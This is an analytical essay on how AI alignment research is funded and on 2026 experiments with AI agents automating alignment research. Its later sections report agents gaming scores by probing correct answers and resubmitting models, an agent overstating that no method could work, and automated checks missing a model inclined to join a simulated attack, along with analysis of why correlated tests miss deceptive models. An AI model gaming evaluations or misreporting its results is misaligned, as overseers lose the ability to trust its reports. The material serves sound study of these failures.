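In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the next phase of the machine learning strand shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team, one suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea on a call.

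ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned call for applications in fields where software controls physical equipment, such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, attributes the change to the rapid advance of AI, which had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

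An ARPA-style programme is meant to allow changes like these. A conventional funder might have spent the £18 million because it had already announced the competition. The people who lost out included researchers who had nearly finished their applications and anyone who had planned to apply to the call that never opened.

The argument for stopping may also apply to the toolkit ARIA is paying for. If AI is improving quickly enough to make specialised training unnecessary, it may soon be able to write a better toolkit. Dalrymple answers that AI companies want difficult new tasks to train on. A proof checker is hard to fool because a proof must cover every case, while a program can pass a set of tests and still be wrong. Tools that exist now could therefore improve the next models, which would make the tools more useful.

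The changes make it harder to tell whether the programme is succeeding. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between, for example, parts of a water system. This would be a real achievement, but it wouldn't protect people from a misaligned AI system as the gatekeeper was supposed to. ARIA has kept the 2024 plan on its website, so outsiders can at least judge the programme against both sets of aims.

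### Steering applicants towards topics

Open Philanthropy did not specify a particular result in its 2025 call for proposals. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Researchers began by submitting a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. Of the 21 research areas, eight were starred as being of special interest, three were marked with a dagger to show that proposals faced a high bar, and ten were unmarked.

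Four of the eight starred areas involved attacking and defending today's language models, for example by finding inputs that make an AI agent do what its developers tried to prevent. There was no star for studying AI systems that trick their raters, which is the problem of the 40,000 lines of code. Daggers marked work on new kinds of model that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new moonshots for aligning superintelligence.

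This ranking partly conflicts with the funder's own account of the problem. Coefficient Giving wrote that making AI safe far beyond human level seemed to need fundamental research, and that it didn't expect straightforward engineering to be enough. Yet it advised applicants choosing between several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger. A high bar is understandable for moonshots, since almost anyone can claim to have a moonshot idea and reviewers have little evidence to judge it by. But the advice probably discouraged some people from submitting such proposals at all.

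It is difficult to find out what the call achieved. Coefficient described it as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, but doesn't seem to have published what it learned. A commenter on the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes* wrote that the funder used to publish all its grants and now features only selected ones. Without a full list, outsiders can't check whether the starred areas received more money or produced better work.

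### How 800 applications became 60 projects

The Alignment Project has published much more about how it chose projects. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new partners later brought the total to £27 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, with an average of £450,000 each.

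Applicants knew the criteria in advance. AISI's *How to apply* lists five: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Under innovation, proposals had to go beyond "incremental improvements to existing work". Cooper and Licato criticised American agencies for very similar wording, because it counts against patient, ordinary work.

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with the help of a research sponsor, a specialist assigned to them. A separate panel assessed the final versions. This arrangement is good for economists or mathematicians who have never worked on alignment, because they get expert advice before the panel assesses their proposals.

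But most rejections came earlier, with about 700 applicants failing at the first stage compared with 41 at the second. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results, so if AISI kept to it, staff had to process well over 100 applications a day. Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work, which supports a quick first screening. But an unfamiliar idea may need more explanation than a short form allows, and would have been at the greatest disadvantage in a one-week screening.

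The successful projects are varied. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how incentives and limits on memory might shape an AI system's behaviour. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces.

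These projects rest on different assumptions, so they should not all fail for the same reason. This was part of their appeal to OpenAI, which wanted to fund "uncorrelated work" that would matter if today's main methods stopped working. Its £5.6 million paid for about 12 projects of average size, from a pool that reviewers had already examined. But none of the five criteria covers how a proposal's chances of success relate to those of the others. The variety may have come from the breadth of the applications or from informal judgement at the end.

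In a small field, the best-informed advisers often have a stake in who gets funded. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Bengio on the project's advisory board. He may have had no say in LawZero's grant, but a funder in this position should record who judged which proposals.

It is too early to judge the results. Grantees normally receive their money monthly, after the work, and have to report on milestones. When a project ends, AISI checks whether the researchers achieved what they had agreed to, but this won't show whether the work mattered. The team that found emergent misalignment, for example, could easily have missed any milestones set for its original question.

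### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the 60 projects in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date in March. By 13 August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* had a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI has given no public reason. The most likely reason is that it lost the people who ran the programme. In June, Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and two members of its alignment team helped found Resolution, and more of the team planned to follow. The first round relied on specialists to help every shortlisted applicant, and few people can do that job. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, and he praised the institute warmly.

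UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the interim director left in August, and that the government had scrapped the department in which it set up the institute. Either change could have delayed a large grant programme. But nobody at AISI seems to have linked the decision to these events or to Resolution, so these explanations remain guesses.

A second round would have been especially valuable because, in Scherer's calculations, it brings most of the benefit of working in stages. AISI could still expand the best projects through its other grants, but the staff who know the first 60 projects best are leaving.

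### Many bets in one organisation

Coefficient Giving agreed to pay Resolution $108 million, with another $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing power. The full $160 million would pay for about 270 projects of the Alignment Project's average size. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the two organisations first spoke, and Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far.

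Irving leads the organisation, which he founded with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. They aim to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want good reasons to believe that it will be safe. They say they know of no single approach that is very likely to provide those reasons, so they plan to pursue many, combining mathematical theory with experiments.

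They could have asked Coefficient to fund a dozen small groups instead. Resolution argues that one organisation is better because partial successes in different areas can complete each other. For example, theorists might prove that two AI systems in a debate do best by being honest, but training might never lead them to honesty. Specialists in how networks learn could help find out what training leads to instead. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will have about six chances to combine their work.

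A large organisation can also share the cost of security, which matters because companies may refuse to give their newest models to small groups that can't protect them. Resolution is independent, so it can speak publicly if it finds only obstacles. Its founders believe that safety research inside AI companies has settled on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

To avoid the same narrowing, Resolution plans to have several research directors who control the direction, hiring and culture of their own areas. But they will all report to Irving and share some assumptions, including that AI systems will soon be able to do much of the research.

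Suppose Resolution pursues six approaches, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. If each still has a 10% chance but all six depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success falls to 37%. Working together would have to double each approach's chance, to 20%, to raise that figure to 48%, which is a lot to expect from better communication. But small groups funded by Coefficient might have shared the same assumption, and then Resolution would be at no disadvantage.

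Reliance on one funder is a separate risk. The forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that a single programme officer's uncertain judgement can practically decide whether a grantee survives. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. Until then, a change of mind at Coefficient could end all of Resolution's approaches at once, whereas no single funder could do that to a dozen groups that each had a different funder.

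Resolution's hiring may also harm the rest of the field. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its recruitment may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it may take mentors away from newcomers without training any itself. Part of the $52 million depends on successful hiring, which gives it another reason to compete for researchers. If the loss of staff did stop the Alignment Project's second round, some of this harm has already occurred.

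### Letting other people choose

A dominant funder can reduce its influence by regranting, which means giving other people a budget and letting them choose the recipients. Manifund, an online funding platform, has given such budgets to individual researchers since 2023, and they explain their choices in public. Regrantors can act quickly and may know able people who would never apply to a foundation. But they add variety only if they disagree with the original funder, and funders tend to pick people whose judgement they trust.

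Resolution's grant includes a small regranting budget for outside alignment research and for shared services that the field relies on. This may help small groups that have lost staff to Resolution. But a research organisation that regrants is choosing among its competitors, and it will probably most easily recognise good work that resembles its own.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks a group of recommenders to estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation that applies. Donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend their shares on whatever they value most, and the donors make the final decisions.

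Giving each recommender control of part of the money can fund different projects than averaging their scores would. Suppose there is money for two of three projects. One recommender scores them 9, 6 and 5, and the other scores them 1, 7 and 6. The averages are 5, 6.5 and 5.5, so the first project comes last and gets nothing, even though it is one recommender's favourite. If each recommender controls half the money, the first project gets funded, along with the other recommender's favourite. This system resembles the golden tickets that some science funders are trying, and nobody seems to have compared its results with those of ordinary scoring either.

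Funders also give money to one another. The Long-Term Future Fund reported in *May 2021* (2021) that it expected to spend $3–8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020, and that it had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1–1.5 million. When one fund pays another, the field may appear to have more independent sources of money than it does.

### What became of some earlier grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is one of the few published attempts to check what alignment grantees did with their money. It reviewed 23 grants that the same small fund had made in two rounds, at least two years after they were made. In the later round, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) chose grants through independent votes and discussion. It reopened applications for two weeks because of an unexpected donation of about $715,000.

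| Outcome, as Sempere judged it | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, but they received only 41% of the money. Little information was available on six grants, and if all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Some of those grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so an outsider who counted missing information as failure would judge them too harshly.

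The review was deliberately quick. Sempere relied mainly on brief internet searches, worked largely alone, and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Not all the grants were for alignment research. One kept a meeting place in Moscow open. Another paid Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average views later rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere judged this result better than expected, but the number of viewers who became researchers is unknown.

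People who had already done similar work seemed to do better than those trying something new. This finding is more useful to a fund that wants reliable grantees than to one that hopes for a breakthrough. Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, then suggested that it might reflect the right amount of risk, but 23 grants are too few to tell.

The fund had grown by the end of 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, who ran it, reported 34 grants totalling $2.1 million and an acceptance rate of 54%, excluding applications they had rejected at first sight. A review of those grants could now draw on five years of evidence.

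### Should funders write down their criteria?

Some critics think the main problem is how funders choose what to fund. They say that many AI safety grantmakers judge applications without written criteria or scores, and that few have worked for funders outside effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the field's early money. A grantmaker may then favour people who think like her without noticing. Applicants don't know what to aim for, and the funder can't learn which of its standards were mistaken. The critics want funders to assign points to each criterion, as many public agencies do.

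This complaint is mainly about grants for policy work and is only partly true of technical research. The Alignment Project published its criteria, and the 2025 call described the research sought in each area. The Long-Term Future Fund published long explanations of its early grants, though Sempere sometimes found the reasoning hard to follow.

Open Philanthropy had also defended informal judgement on principle in its essay on hits-based giving. It said it did not expect to justify itself fully in writing, because the best opportunities can depend on hunches and on knowledge that is hard to set down. A rigid points system could reject those opportunities. The critics reply that a funder could still overrule the points if it recorded why.

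That seems a reasonable compromise, since it takes a grantmaker perhaps an hour and leaves her free to follow a hunch. It wouldn't necessarily improve her choices. The NIH's formal scores barely distinguish between its better proposals, but researchers know this only because the agency kept the scores.

### What funders could record now

None of the five large programmes has yet produced an outcome that a funder could use to judge whether its plan was good. OpenAI ended its programme early, ARIA changed its aims, and Resolution has barely begun. The useful evidence on the two grant programmes may already be in the funders' files, or it will soon be lost.

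AISI could compare its 60 grant winners with the 41 applicants it shortlisted and then rejected, who were offered the same help. If someone contacted all 101 in 2029, AISI could learn how many of the rejected projects went ahead with other money and what the grants had added. The answer would be rough, even if AISI compared only applicants with similar scores. If 12 of the 60 funded projects and four of the 41 others led to methods that AI companies used, chance could easily explain the difference.

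Larger organisations need a different kind of record. Each of Resolution's research directors could write down the assumption their approach depends on and what finding would be a reason to stop. Coefficient could then see whether the approaches are as varied as they look and whether directors drop the ones that fail. ARIA did something like this when it declared a hypothesis false, though the declaration would have been more convincing if ARIA had said in 2024 what would count against the hypothesis.

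Funders have decent reasons for publishing so little. Sempere kept most of his assessments private because a public verdict of failure could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk, and because he might be wrong. A funder could ask for consent in the grant agreement and publish only totals, while sharing the details with other funders. Staff time is harder to find than money, but one percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 is $10 million, enough to pay outside evaluators for several years. The evaluators' job would be much easier if grantmakers recorded, when they made each grant, why they chose the project and which colleagues disagreed.

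## Experiments in automating alignment research

Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, but a funder can rent computing power almost immediately. If AI agents could turn computing power into research results at a known rate, a funder could plan alignment progress much as it plans other purchases. Several groups tested parts of this idea in 2026 through automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the reasoning, coding or experimentation.

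### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, assigned agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 to train unwanted behaviors out of much smaller models. The researchers chose ten well-studied failures: agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy), lying under pressure, obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), following instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, leaking private information, exploiting loopholes in a goal, and hiding uncertainty.

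For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents shared results and code on a forum, so they could build on one another's work. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

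Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that scored 0.4 on two benchmarks and zero on a third scored zero overall, though its ordinary average would be 0.27. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

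The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results and the researchers couldn't. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. The human baseline was weak on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

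An agent still cost far less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the cost of the chips, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help align a stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies need. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 training examples that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the score covered only the same ten failures.

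Chen, Wen and Kirchner first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" and described the failures as "well-characterized". The new title is fairer, because the agents had a benchmark for every failure they worked on.

### When a high score doesn't carry over

An earlier Anthropic experiment gives a reason to be careful with such scores. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, examined how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied before. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Nine AI agents closed 97% of the gap in five days, for about $18,000.

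The researchers then tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they adapted it badly, and they tried only one simple version. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

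The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and checked whether their score rose, which revealed the correct answers. In the later study, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

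### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that analyses tables of data could detect that new data differs from what it has seen before. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

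The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own. But they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too easily, often after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of the requested kind could work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their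 budget for model use unspent.

Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures, but this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, but it is hard to blame bias for the rejections, since the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team plans to repeat the work with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the result may soon be out of date.

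### Which kind of work a breakthrough needs

Both studies relied mainly on the same model, so the model's general ability can't explain why the results were so different. The standards differed, and it is easier to beat an idea that someone developed in a day than to match months of work. The agents in Anthropic's study also got a score after every attempt, and with about 150 attempts, an agent can make steady progress even if it is poor at judging which ideas are good. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to start again.

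Work on a measurable target can produce a breakthrough, as it did with the ImageNet result of 2012, but only after someone has built a test that measures what the field cares about. For systems more capable than their overseers, alignment researchers must either invent such a test or evaluate results without one, and both require open-ended judgement. A breakthrough on this problem, the central one in alignment, therefore probably requires the kind of work the agents failed at.

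Agents aren't yet good at inventing the tests themselves, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta published in October. In the study, an agent built benchmarks for AI researchers, and Claude Opus 5 then took them. Claude scored 98 out of 100 on a benchmark that the agent had designed without human direction, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. Another benchmark involved judging whether authors had answered a reviewer's criticism. Claude scored 83 on the version the agent built with one sentence of human direction, and 66 on a harder version the agent built with detailed instructions and chosen source material.

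The score of 98 comes from a single run in which the agent also chose the topic, so human direction may not explain the whole difference. A hard benchmark can also measure the wrong thing, and AI judges checked for validity. Other work from the autumn has kept to fixed targets. *ReSI* (2026), for example, describes a system that repeatedly looks for weaknesses in a model and tries to repair them, but checks each update against a fixed standard.

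### Mistakes that many runs share

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They were concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in predictable ways, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies about a much larger one.

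Training agents on human approval doesn't correct the mistakes that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Other sciences can correct such errors through later experiments, but a company might release a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

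Errors are especially dangerous when many results share them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and the model passes ten tests for this. An honest model would pass every test, and a deceptive one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 0.02%. But if they all rest on the same assumption, so that a deceptive model passes either all of them or none, the chance only falls to about 11%. Someone who wrongly treats the tests as independent will be far too confident that the model is honest, even if every test was carried out correctly.

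Agents that run on the same model are likely to share assumptions. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used one family of training methods. Wen and colleagues prevented this narrowing by assigning each agent a different research direction, and their agents improved faster. But Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents on different human ideas, and more varied ideas weren't associated with higher scores.

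Variety may matter less when a score shows agents which approach is working. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents switched to another training method once it performed better. But a score can't correct an assumption that none of the benchmarks tests, so a funder most needs variety when the research depends on such assumptions. The funder could use models from several companies, though these learn from much of the same text and may still share blind spots.

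The same problem affects checks on the agents' work. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, checked their code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that it doesn't recognise. Automated tests can also miss serious problems in the models under study. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in one partly trained model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

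### Theory as a second check

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who helped raise these objections, later helped found Resolution, which is betting heavily on automation. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and Resolution argues that researchers can screen out more false progress by combining theory with experiments. A theory predicts what an experiment should find, so the experiment can expose a bad theory.

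Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which ten are real advances. An experimental check that accepts all the real ones and 10% of the false ones leaves ten real results and 99 false ones. If an equally accurate theoretical check with independent errors is then applied, only about ten false results remain, few enough for people to examine closely. If both checks accept the same false results, all 99 remain.

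Theoretical work has a good chance of containing different mistakes, because a computer can check a formal proof without relying on the model that wrote it. An internal OpenAI model has already settled one question in alignment theory by disproving the Alignment Research Center's conjecture. But a proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions, and Resolution concedes that its theories will describe simplified cases. Someone still has to choose the right definitions, which Resolution's founders think may be the hardest part of mathematics. If an agent uses a bad definition of honesty in both the proof and the experiment, neither will catch the error.

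Resolution therefore plans to keep experienced people in charge of choosing problems and to have models from different companies check one another. Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues' paper as describing their worries.

### What a funder would be buying

For failures that already have good benchmarks, spending on computing power seems to produce progress more predictably than hiring. The agents improved on all ten failures, and a funder could have estimated the cost in advance. A funder that paid for a hundred such projects instead of ten could reasonably expect progress on many more known failures, but not ten times the chance of a breakthrough, because the results of a hundred runs of one model may be correlated.

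Part of the budget would move from salaries to computing. This has begun at Resolution, whose grant will pay for model use and chips as well as staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation already do 5.7 days of work for each day of human work. But an outside funder would buy much of its research labour from the companies whose systems it wants to make safe, and those companies can restrict what they sell. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model as a researcher because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

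Cheap research labour may also help capability research more than alignment research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that training on tasks with checkable answers may make AI better at the former. If so, alignment research could advance faster than it does today and still fall further behind capability research.

People who can judge the results would become the scarcest resource. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week as possibly harmful, and that people read about 50 of them. Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to move from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. A funder could respond by paying experienced researchers to build benchmarks, keep some secret from the agents, and try to break the methods that score best.

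Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in a later stage of automation to that of a funding body assessing the results of a grant. The comparison is not reassuring, because reviewers are poor at distinguishing among good proposals. But funders have access to grantees with unpublished work, which would help them test automated researchers. They could ask willing grantees for a research question, give it to an agent, and have the grantees grade the answer, as Kirgis and colleagues did. The model use would cost a few thousand dollars per question, and each review would take days of an expert's time. Repeating the exercise with each new model would show the funder whether agents were getting better at the open-ended work that it can't yet buy.
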